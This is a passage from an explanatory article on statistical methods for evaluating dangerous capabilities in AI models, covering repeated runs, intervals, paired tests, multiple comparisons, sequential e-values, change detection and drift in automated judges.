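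For a fixed total number of attempts, the second term of the variance is the same however the developer divides them among tasks, so the best design uses as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues compare 100 tasks attempted four times each with ten tasks attempted 40 times each. When the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, the first design has a 68% lower standard error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, where differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance. Attempting each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design with the same budget that covered all the available questions before varying the prompts.

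Realistic dangerous tasks are expensive to build, though, and a developer may run out of them long before running out of computing power. Repeats are then the main way left to reduce error. They also make it possible to estimate noise, which *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out can't be done with a single run.

Repeats help much more if the claim concerns only accuracy on the 50 tasks in the suite, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that, for such a claim, sampling *M* of a benchmark's $N_0$ items multiplies the between-item term by $1-M/N_0$, so the term disappears once the evaluator has run every item. In the example, five attempts per task would cut the standard error of benchmark accuracy from 3.0 points to 1.3. The standard error of generalized accuracy, which matters more for misuse, would still be 3.3 points.

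For generalized accuracy, NIST fits mixed models, which are regressions that estimate how much of the variation comes from the difficulty of individual questions. In simulations and on data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, these regressions gave correct estimates and quantified uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression.

### How much agents vary between runs

Repeated runs of an AI agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can diverge at many points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They tested 12 combinations of three models, two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and ran each combination ten times. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores differed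 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations reached 1.8 points.

The model's output varied between runs even at temperature zero, which in theory should make it repeat exactly. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still alter the calculations slightly. In one pair of these runs, the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reasoning were identical. The next phrase differed, which led one run to search files more broadly than the other, and only the run with the broader search solved the task. A developer can't remove this variation by fixing the settings, so the rule has to allow for it.

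These standard deviations also give an estimate of the intraclass correlation. One agent, based on DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Since all runs used the same 500 tasks, that spread reflects only the within-task variance, which comes to about 0.11, or half of the total variance of 0.23. The intraclass correlation is therefore about 0.5. For a stronger agent that averaged 63.5%, the same calculation gives about 0.74. Both values are approximate because a standard deviation from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter.

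*AgentLens* (2026) found similar variation when it ran one coding agent five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The paper describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable cases, although that set is half of the total. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but this does not measure how much the index would change with different scenarios.

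In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) studied how many repetitions an evaluation needs. They ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish and with two styles of prompt. The average intraclass correlation was 0.68. The average standard error fell by 5%, from 0.0288 with one run to 0.0273 with three. They describe this as roughly a $1/\sqrt{R}$ law for *R* runs, but under that law the standard error would have fallen to 0.0166. With an intraclass correlation of 0.68 and a fresh sample of problems, the effective sample size implies a reduction of about 11%, which is much closer to the 5% they found.

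They found a larger benefit for rankings. In 10 of 12 cases, a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three-run aggregate, and two runs removed about 83% of these inversions. However, they treated the aggregate as the correct ranking, and it includes the runs they compared with it. Agreement was therefore bound to improve as they added runs, and it was perfect by construction with all three. A stable ranking also doesn't show which side of a capability threshold a model is on.

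The table shows what these correlations would mean for 50 tasks.

| Source of the correlation | Intraclass correlation | Worth of 5 attempts per task | Limit with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.30 | 113 | 164 |
| DeepSWE-preview agent (Bjarnason and colleagues) | about 0.5 | 83 | 100 |
| Average over mathematics settings (Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues) | 0.68 | 67 | 74 |
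| GPT-5 on the easiest level of GAIA (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.77 | 61 | 65 |

The top row may be closest to a dangerous-capability test, because GPT-4o passed only 6.6% of attempts at those questions. Mustahsan and colleagues call an intraclass correlation below 0.5 "poor reliability", because one run is then weak evidence of which tasks the agent can do. But a developer who only needs the average success rate gains most from repeated runs when the correlation is low, so the label is not a reason to avoid pooling runs.

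If a language model grades the attempts, having it grade the same answer again adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the effective-sample-size formula to repeated ratings and finds that ten ratings of an answer by the same model are worth between one and two independent ones. *Ask Which, Not How Good* adds that a grader may systematically favour one system. Only more graders, not more tasks, reduce that error.

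### Intervals from few runs

The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that can fail badly in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluation datasets of 3 to 100 results each. In the small datasets, only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, contained the true rate about as often as they should.

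*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measures how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true value for pass-or-fail data. With 15 results, intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data, did so 69% of the time, and ordinary *t*-intervals 72%. With 50 results, both reached 88%. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95% at both sizes. On data from real evaluations the shortfall was smaller, and the bootstrap and *t*-intervals both reached about 94% with 50 results. The problem is worst when scores are near zero, as most are on dangerous tasks.

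A better interval formula doesn't correct for repeated attempts at the same tasks. If a model succeeds in 25 of 250 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 6.9% to 14.3% when the attempts are treated as independent. Using the effective sample size of 83 instead widens the interval to between 5.2% and 18.3%.

Published results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, show how little ten runs can settle. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the whole attack, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same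 model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

The exact 95% interval is 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this far in favour of the newer one 18% of the time. So the doubling by itself is weak evidence of improvement. AISI also had evidence from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed before.

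How much the wide interval matters depends on the question. Three successes show that the model can carry out the simulated attack. But a test of whether its success rate on this range is above 10% gives a p-value of 0.07, which would not trigger the alarm at the 5% level. All of AISI's attempts, however many it makes, are also on one network. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5, ten attempts at a single task are worth 1.8 independent ones for judging performance on networks in general.

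AISI's charts for the range shade the area between the best and worst runs. That area tends to widen as runs are added, so the shaded areas for a model with 15 runs and one with five aren't comparable. For its separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI resamples both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times, which captures both sources of variation. But the estimates for long tasks still depend on only six tasks that would take experts eight hours or more.

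### Comparing a model with its predecessor

When a developer runs two models on the same tasks, the difficulty of those tasks affects both scores, and comparing their results task by task can remove much of that variation. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of McNemar's test (1947) in this way to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has damaged it. The same test can show whether a new model is better than an old one at dangerous tasks.

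The test uses only the tasks on which the two models get different results. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the new model passes and *c* the number that only the old model passes. If the models are equally capable, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either model, so *b* follows a binomial distribution with *b* + *c* trials and a probability of one half. The p-value is the chance, under that distribution, of a split at least this favourable to the new model.

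Suppose the old model passes 5 of 50 tasks and the new one passes 10. If the new model passes the same five and five more, the models differ on five tasks, all in the new model's favor, and the p-value is 1/32, or 0.03. If it passes eight tasks that the old model failed and fails three that the old one passed, the p-value is 0.11. A test that ignored the pairing would give 0.13 in both cases. A developer who stores only total scores can't use the paired test, which is more sensitive.

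Kübler and colleagues ran several versions of the open model Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions. Repeating the evaluation with the same model and settings changed the outcome on 1.3% of questions, although overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points. One version used less precise arithmetic for part of its calculations, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. A rule of thumb that allows drops of up to 2 points would have passed this version, but the paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002.

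They also recommend removing questions whose outcome is unlikely to change, because these use compute without helping to show whether a model has become worse. In one benchmark, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions had the same outcome in all ten trial runs. Removing such questions makes sense when testing compressed copies of a model, but it would be dangerous in an escalation rule, because a more capable successor would show its new abilities on the tasks that the old model always fails.

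The paired test, like a ranking against earlier releases, can't show that a model has reached the capability threshold. It also needs one pair of results per task, so if the developer makes five attempts at each task, the comparison should use the difference between the two models' averages on that task. Treating all 250 pairs as independent would again overstate the evidence.

### Any run, most runs or all runs

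Instead of pooling attempts, the developer can apply the rule to each run and then combine the verdicts. Suppose each of *m* independent runs triggers an alarm with probability *a*. The chance that none does is $(1-a)^m$, so the chance that at least one does is

$$P(\text{any}) = 1-(1-a)^m.$$

The chance that every run triggers an alarm is $a^m$. For an odd number of runs, the chance that a majority do is

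$$P(\text{majority}) = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{j}a^j(1-a)^{m-j}.$$

In the example, *a* is 2.45% when a model's true success rate is 10% (the threshold) and 56% when it is 20%. The table applies the formulas to five runs of 50 fresh tasks each and also includes some rules with other cutoffs.

| Rule | Acts at a true rate of 10% | Acts at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One run scores 10 or more | 2.45% | 56% |
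| Any of five runs scores 10 or more | 11.7% | 98% |
| At least three of five score 10 or more | 0.014% | 60% |
| All five score 10 or more | under 0.001% | 5% |
| Any of five runs scores 11 or more | 4.6% | 93% |
| At least three of five score 8 or more | 1.5% | 95% |
| Total over 250 tasks is 34 or more | 4.1% | 99.7% |
| Total over 250 tasks is 45 or more | 0.008% | 81% |

If an alarm test requires all five runs to agree, the developer misses a model at twice the threshold 95% of the time. The majority rule does poorly in the third row mainly because it keeps a cutoff meant for a single run. It does well with a cutoff of eight. A framework that requires three of five runs to exceed the cutoff therefore hasn't specified its error rates unless it also explains how the cutoff was chosen.

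Pooling the runs still does better. A cutoff of 34 on the total has lower error rates of both kinds than the "any" rule with a cutoff of 11. A cutoff of 45 on the total has fewer false alarms than the original majority rule and detects many more models at 20%. Pooling does better because reducing each run to a verdict discards most of its information. A run with nine successes and a run with none both count as "no alarm", although the first is much more worrying.

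Separate verdicts make more sense when the runs differ in method. If one team uses simple prompts and another gives the model better tools, the average of their results describes neither method, and an attacker would choose whichever works best. The developer would therefore probably want to act if any method triggers the alarm, and should set a stricter cutoff for each to limit false alarms.

The formulas fail when the runs share tasks. In the extreme case, where a model always passes or always fails a given task, five runs of the same suite give five identical verdicts. The "any", "majority" and "all" rules then all have a false alarm rate of 2.45% and detect a model at 20% only 56% of the time. At an intermediate intraclass correlation of 0.5, a normal approximation gives the "any" rule a false alarm rate of about 9% and a detection rate of about 87%, compared with 11.7% and 98% for independent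 runs.

The coding agents give a real example of this dependence. On a single attempt, the DeepSWE-preview agent solved 34.4% of tasks. If its attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, it would solve 88% at least once in five attempts and under 1% all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times.

These two figures, known as pass@5 and pass^5, apply the "any" and "all" rules within each task instead of to whole runs, which changes what the suite measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, makes this point in its guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends power analysis and several trials per item but doesn't set a number of runs.

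A model at the 10% threshold with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, again with beta-distributed success rates, will solve about 21% of tasks at least once in five attempts. If the developer counts those tasks as successes but keeps the cutoff of ten, the false alarm rate rises from 2.45% to 63%. Allowing five attempts may well be realistic, because an attacker can often retry, but the capability threshold must then also refer to success within five attempts. Each task gives one result under that definition, so the ordinary binomial calculation applies again.

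### Retrying until the model passes

Rule-out tests, which treat a model as dangerous until the results show otherwise, turn the "any" rule into a hazard. In the example, a model at the threshold has a 3.4% chance of succeeding on at most one of 50 tasks and so passing. If the developer retries with fresh tasks after every failure, up to five tries in all, and releases the model as soon as it passes, the chance of wrongful release is

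$$1-(1-0.034)^5 = 15.8\%.$$

With 21 tries it exceeds one half.

Retrying is tempting because it also helps harmless models pass. A model with a true success rate of 5% passes a single test only 28% of the time but has an 81% chance of passing at least once in five tests. A developer who believes the model is safe will see each failure as bad luck, and if the true rate is 5%, the developer may be right.

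Pooling gives the harmless model this second chance without the extra risk. With 250 tasks, the rule-out test at the 5% level allows up to 16 successes. A model at the threshold then passes 3.1% of the time, and a model with a 5% success rate passes about 87% of the time. Both figures are better than with five separate tries, but the developer usually has to run all 250 tasks, whereas retrying can stop early. Alternatively, the developer can allow up to five tries but require the model to fail every task in a run to pass. This limits the total chance of wrongful release at the threshold to 2.5%, but a model with a 5% success rate then passes only a third of the time.

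Some reruns are legitimate, for example after a server crash. But developers may look for technical faults mainly in runs with unwelcome results, so they should decide beforehand which faults void a run and apply those criteria without knowing the score. Studies of agents differ on how to count incomplete runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which separates differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise, excludes runs that exhaust their budget or otherwise don't finish. Mustahsan and colleagues record timeouts as wrong answers. In a test for dangerous capabilities, counting a timeout as a failure makes release more likely, even though the model might have succeeded with more time.

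### Several capabilities

Developers usually test for several dangers at once. Suppose a developer tests for four, each with its own suite of 50 tasks and a 10% threshold, and escalates if the model succeeds on ten or more tasks in any suite. If the results are independent, a model exactly at all four thresholds triggers escalation 9.5% of the time, although each test has a false alarm rate of only 2.45%.

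The developer can hold the overall rate at 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Each suite is then tested at the 1.25% level, which raises its cutoff to 11 successes. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances, about 3.7%, however the tests depend on one another. The higher cutoff also reduces the chance of detecting a model with a 20% success rate on a single capability from 56% to 42%.

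As with any cutoff, whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. The correction makes most sense if a single alarm would stop the whole release.

It also applies when a developer analyses the same results in several ways. Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks by three methods. One adds up all the disagreements between the two models and works best when the change affects every benchmark. Another uses the largest standardised change and works best when only one benchmark is affected. The third, Fisher's method, is a compromise. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which they acknowledge limits the false alarm rate only to 15%. They flagged a compressed version of a larger Llama model, which had p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Under a correction that holds the overall rate at 5%, the model would pass, because a p-value would have to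 be below 0.017 to flag it.

A release rule that requires the model to pass every rule-out test needs no such correction. If the model is at or above the threshold on any capability, the developer can release it only if it passes the test for that capability, which happens at most 3.4% of the time. The other tests can only lower the chance of wrongful release, however the results depend on one another.

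Requiring a model to pass all four tests holds back more harmless models. A model with a true success rate of 2% on every capability passes a single 50-task test 74% of the time, but if the results are independent, it passes all four only 29% of the time. At 5% on every capability, it passes all four less than 1% of the time. Larger suites make these failures less common. With 89 tasks per capability and up to four successes allowed on each, the model at 2% passes all four tests 87% of the time. With 116 tasks and up to six successes, it passes all four 96% of the time, and the limit on wrongful release is still 5%.

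## Repeated looks at successive checkpoints

Developers often test a model many times before release. They watch scores come in during a run and test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Each time someone applies the rule, that counts as one look. A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single look, and every further look gives a harmless model another chance to trigger the alarm.

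### Stopping when the result suits

Most textbook tests assume that the analyst looks once, after collecting a sample of fixed size. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) quotes the statistician Peter Armitage's explanation that the pioneers of the theory worked in agriculture, where the outcome of a field trial arrives long after the trial begins. An evaluator who sees a score build up task by task can stop at any time, including when the score crosses the cutoff.

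In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how often an analyst gets a false positive by testing after every new observation and stopping at the first significant result. The Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) simulated their calculation for a fair coin and matched the original to about one significant figure. With a 5% test after every toss, the analyst wrongly declares the coin biased about 17% of the time within 50 tosses, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150.

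Fewer looks inflate the overall false-positive rate less. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives this rate for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, along with the stricter significance level per look that would hold it at 5%.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
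|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |

With endless looks the chance reaches 100%.

Suppose the developer in the running example applies the 5% binomial test after every task. Two successes in the first three tasks then trigger an alarm, as do three in the first eight. A model with a true success rate of 10% triggers an alarm within 50 tasks 13.5% of the time, compared with 2.45% for a single look at the end. Testing after every task also raises the power against a model with a true success rate of 20% from 56% to 75%. But a single look at the end with a cutoff of eight successes does better on both counts, with a 12.2% false alarm rate and 81% power.

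The same habit weakens a rule-out test, in which the data must show that the model is safe. If the developer applies that test after every task and stops as soon as the model passes, a model at the threshold passes 7.2% of the time instead of 3.4%.

### Planned looks and an error budget

Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had analysed results while their trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. He recommended that organisers decide the number of looks in advance and use the stricter significance level from the table at each one.

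Pocock's example is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks at the data. At the last look, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one treatment and 31 of 59 to the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would be significant in a trial with a single analysis but was above the 0.0158 threshold for five looks. Pocock therefore called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

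The developer can divide the allowed 5% false alarm rate among looks. A single look at the 50-task suite with a cutoff of ten uses only 2.45%, because scores are whole numbers. The developer can use much of the rest for an earlier look, for example by also acting if the model succeeds on six or more of the first 25 tasks. This raises the total false alarm rate at the threshold to 4.7%. Power against a model with a true success rate of 20% rises from 56% to 61%, and the developer catches 38% of such models halfway through the suite.

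Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, gave a way to limit false alarms across repeated looks without fixing the number or spacing of looks in advance. The analyst chooses a spending function, which sets how much of the permitted error may have been used by the time a given fraction of the data has arrived. At each look, the analyst sets the cutoff so that the total chance of a false alarm so far stays within that amount. The timing of the looks must not depend on the results.

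Spending functions differ in how much of the total false-alarm probability they allow at early looks. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount two decades of debate about this among trial statisticians. Most of them eventually favoured designs that require very strong evidence at early looks. A developer might reasonably choose differently, since an early alarm on a dangerous model can prevent harm and an early false alarm may take up only a week of testing.

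### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s for quality control, lets the analyst check the results after every observation. The analyst chooses two specific hypotheses and tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under one than under the other.

To compare a success rate of 20% with one of 10%, the developer starts the likelihood ratio at 1 and updates it after each task. A success is twice as probable at 20% as at 10%, so it multiplies the ratio by 2. A failure multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or 8/9. To limit both error rates to about 5%, the developer declares danger when the ratio reaches 19, clears the model when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues testing.

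A fixed suite needs about 140 tasks to achieve these error rates. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs about 60 tasks on average if the true rate is 20% and 72 if it is 10%. The average rises to about 106 if the true rate is about 14.5%, because the ratio then has no tendency to move in either direction. An individual test can take much longer. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be why clinical trials have rarely used the method.

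This test clears a model by rejecting a rate of 20%, which does not rule out a rate of 10%. Twenty-five failures in a row are enough to clear a model, and about 95% of models exactly at the capability threshold are eventually cleared. A developer who wants to rule out a rate of 10% has to design the test so that clearing a model requires rejecting 10%.

### An e-value for the 50 tasks

Wald's ratio is also an e-value for the hypothesis that the true success rate is no higher than 10%, since its average is at most 1 whenever that hypothesis is true. If the true rate is *r*, the average multiplier for one task is

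$$2r + \tfrac{8}{9}(1-r) = \tfrac{8}{9} + \tfrac{10}{9}r.$$

The average multiplier is exactly 1 when *r* is 10% and lower for every smaller rate. If each task is a fresh random draw, the average multiplier stays at or below 1 whatever happened on earlier tasks, so the average of the running product also stays at or below 1.

The alarm goes off when the product reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/20 (Ville's inequality). The product is then like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays a fair or unfavourable game. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, the average final wealth is still at most 1. Reaching the target means having at least 20 units, so the gambler can reach it in at most one case in twenty.

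After *n* tasks with *k* successes, the e-value is

$$E = 2^k \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{n-k}.$$

With 50 tasks, ten successes give an e-value of 9.2 and eleven give 20.7, so the e-value rule requires one more success than the binomial test, but the developer can check the e-value after every task. The table compares the rules over 50 tasks.

| Rule | Acts at a true rate of 10% | Acts at a true rate of 20% |
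|---|---|---|
| One look after 50 tasks, cutoff 10 | 2.45% | 56% |
| 5% binomial test after every task | 13.5% | 75% |
| Looks after 25 tasks (cutoff 6) and 50 tasks (cutoff 10) | 4.7% | 61% |
| E-value checked after every task, alarm at 20 | 1.8% | 47% |

The e-value has the lowest power because its guarantee also covers tasks the developer hasn't run yet. If the model succeeds on nine of the 50 tasks, the binomial p-value is 0.058. A developer who then decided to run more tasks and repeat the binomial test would lose the 5% guarantee. With the e-value, which is 4.1 after the same 50 tasks, the developer can run more tasks and keep the guarantee. Four successes in the next 14 tasks would trigger the alarm.

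Simulations show a similar trade-off. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies comparing two groups of pupils, with 100 looks at the data as each group grew to as many as 1,000 pupils. Repeated tests at the 5% level gave false positives 37.6% of the time, while three versions of an e-process, a running e-value, gave them about 2% of the time. But one of those versions detected a real effect in only 48% of studies by 400 pupils per group and 92% by 1,000. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) simulated pairs of data streams with a 10% success rate. Repeated conventional tests again quickly exceeded their nominal error rate, while e-values stayed within it. If a developer knows there will be only two looks, a planned error budget is the better choice.

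A developer can also use an e-value to rule out danger. To test the null hypothesis that the success rate is 10% or more, the developer keeps a running product, multiplying by 1/5 for each success and 49/45 for each failure, the likelihood ratios for a rate of 2% against 10%. The average multiplier is 1 at a true rate of 10% and lower above it. The model can be released when the product reaches 20, which takes 36 failures in a row, or 55 failures if there is one success. A fixed rule-out test needs only 29 failures, but with the e-value the developer can keep testing after early successes without the added risk that comes from rerunning a fixed test until it passes. A model with a 2% success rate needs about 60 tasks on average. One at 5% makes almost no progress, because the multipliers were chosen for a rate of 2%.

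### Releasing the output of an AI workflow

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* applies e-values to systems that write an answer, score it and revise it until it seems good enough. Each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to score highly. The paper proves that if the probability of a misleadingly good result is at least *c* in each round, the chance of a wrongful release within *T* rounds is at least $1-e^{-cT}$. With a 2% chance per round, this lower bound reaches 63% after 50 rounds.

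The scores have no known distribution, so the developer can't calculate a likelihood ratio. The paper's method instead ranks each new score against a pool of wrong answers that scored unusually well, which gives a p-value. It converts the p-values into e-values, multiplies them and releases the answer when the product reaches 1/*a*, where *a* is the permitted error rate. One standard conversion is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, whose average is 1 when *p* is uniform. Under this conversion, a p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of 2.2, and four such rounds give 25, which exceeds the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. In a case study on coding tasks, combining scores this way let the system release many correct programs even when no single score was decisive, with fewer premature wrong releases than simpler rules.

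The guarantee holds only if wrong answers in deployment don't tend to score higher than those in the pool, whatever happened in earlier rounds. It limits only how often the system releases an answer to a task it can't solve reliably, so the system may still release an early wrong answer on a task it can solve.

### When the model itself changes

The methods so far assume that each look adds data about the same model. A later checkpoint is a different model, and its true success rate may be higher, so the developer has to decide which hypothesis the accumulated evidence tests.

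One option is to test each checkpoint separately on 50 fresh tasks. If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten tests is 40%. Ten looks at accumulating data raise the error rate only to 19%, because consecutive looks share most of their data. With the cutoff of ten successes, each checkpoint at the threshold has only a 2.45% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one is still 22% over ten such checkpoints and exceeds 50% at the 28th.

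The developer can divide a total false-alarm probability of 5% among the checkpoints. If the number of checkpoints is unknown, each one can receive half of what remains, so the first gets 2.5%, the next 1.25% and so on. The cutoff then rises from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 successes over the first four checkpoints, and power against a model with a 20% success rate falls from 56% to 19%. This is a poor arrangement for a model that is getting more capable, because power is lowest at the later checkpoints, when the model is most dangerous. With ten planned checkpoints and equal shares, the cutoff is 12 and power is 29% at every checkpoint. Using a larger suite at each checkpoint, or fewer checkpoints, would increase power.

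Another option is to carry one e-value through the whole series. If every checkpoint is at or below the threshold and the tasks are always fresh, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. However, low scores at early checkpoints reduce the e-value and so delay a later alarm. A checkpoint that succeeds on two of 50 tasks multiplies the e-value by 0.014, so two such checkpoints reduce it to about 0.0002. If each later checkpoint succeeds on ten of 50 tasks, which multiplies the e-value by 9.2, the alarm goes off at the sixth of them. It would go off at the 21st if there had been ten low-scoring checkpoints first, and at the second if there had been none.

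Carrying over evidence is more dangerous in a rule-out test. If a single checkpoint fails all 50 tasks, the e-value for ruling out danger reaches 71, well above the release level of 20. If the developer counted that result in favour of later checkpoints, a much more capable final model could be released because an earlier one failed the tasks. Release should depend only on tests of the model that the developer intends to release.

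### Detecting a change

Change-detection methods discard old evidence from quiet periods. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a 1950s technique for detecting shifts in factory processes. In the example, the developer multiplies by 2 and 8/9 as before, but resets the value to 1 before the next task whenever it has fallen below 1, so a long quiet period can't build up a deficit. If later checkpoints each succeed on ten of 50 tasks, a CUSUM alarm set at 1,000 goes off by the fourth of them, however many quiet checkpoints came before.

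Resetting the value changes the guarantee. A monitor that keeps starting afresh will eventually raise a false alarm, so the 5% limit over an unlimited future no longer holds. CUSUM instead promises a long average time between false alarms. A close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, shows why. It adds 1 to the running value before each multiplication:

$$M_t = (M_{t-1}+1) \times \text{multiplier}.$$

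Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the average of *M* rises by at most 1 per task. If the alarm goes off when *M* reaches 1,000, the monitor must therefore run for at least 1,000 tasks on average before a false alarm. The CUSUM value is never higher than *M*, so it has the same guarantee. E-detectors extend the idea to other e-values. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) describe the e-detector guarantee as control of the average run length.

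An average of 1,000 tasks before a false alarm is only 20 checkpoints of 50 tasks each, and some false alarms will come much sooner. The argument also shows that the chance of a false alarm within *N* tasks is at most *N* divided by the alarm level. To keep that chance at or below 5% over 20 checkpoints, the developer would set the level at 20,000. In the example, this delays the alarm from the fourth dangerous checkpoint to the fifth. A lower level may be acceptable if an alarm only starts a review.

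### Stopping on precision

AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation early to save computing power. According to *Optimal stopping*, it stops when the credible interval, a Bayesian range for the model's performance, is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it skipped between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without affecting the score estimates. The share skipped would be smaller for an evaluation with fewer planned trials.

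A rule that stops on precision ends testing once the interval is narrow enough, whether or not the verdict is clear. If a model succeeds on eight of its first ten tasks, the evidence that its success rate is above 10% is overwhelming, but with a flat prior the 95% credible interval still runs from about 48% to 94%. Conversely, a narrow interval can leave the verdict open if it contains the capability threshold. Because the rule doesn't wait for the score to reach a particular side of the threshold, it avoids the worst of the inflation described by Armitage and colleagues.

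Precision still depends on the results. Suppose the developer uses a flat prior and stops testing when the interval is narrower than 12 percentage points. Testing stops after roughly 100 tasks if the model keeps scoring about 10%, but after only 28 if it fails every task. A model at the threshold fails its first 28 tasks 5.2% of the time, and the developer would then stop one task short of the 29 that the fixed rule-out test needs.

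This rule is cruder than optstop, which requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to detect. AISI also lets evaluators run optstop in a "shadow" mode that reports when it would have stopped but lets the evaluation continue. This would be a sensible precaution before using optstop on dangerous tasks.

Ordinary confidence intervals have a related problem. Their guarantee applies to a sample size chosen in advance and may fail if the evaluator uses the interval to decide when to stop, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. A confidence sequence lets the evaluator stop at any time because it is a series of intervals that, with, say, 95% probability, all contain the true value. At that level, it keeps every candidate value whose e-value has not reached 20.

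*CELEUS* (2026) builds such intervals for language model evaluations and reaches its target precision with 54–62% fewer samples than the methods it was compared with. It chooses which questions to test next and uses predicted scores for the rest. But the saving applies mainly to performance on a fixed pool of questions. To make a claim about the wider population, CELEUS adds a correction that depends on the size of the whole pool. For a pool of 50 pass-or-fail tasks, with half of a 5% error budget assigned to this step, the correction is 21 percentage points in each direction, whichever stopping rule is used.

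### Changes in the automated judge

Scores may rise from one checkpoint to the next because the grader has changed. Many evaluations use another language model as a judge, often through an online service whose provider can update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system under test.

Before monitoring begins, the evaluator sets aside a fixed set of human-graded answers, called anchors. The current judge regrades a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, and an e-process tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. Since the anchors and their human grades don't change, only a change in the judge can move this gap. A second e-process monitors the system's own scores. If only the second e-process raises an alarm, the evaluator attributes the change to the system. If the anchor e-process raises an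 alarm first, or within a set period after the system's alarm, the evaluator attributes the change to the judge.

Li tested the method on two real changes to the judge. It correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs when one version of Google's Gemini replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs when the judge received stricter instructions. Errors can occur because a changed judge also affects the system's scores, so the main monitor may signal a change in the system before the anchors reveal the change in the judge. On summarisation data, where the stricter instructions moved the grades further, the method was correct in all 240 runs.

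He also tested what he describes as common industry practice, a 5% test on a rolling window, repeated after every observation. This test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In runs with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

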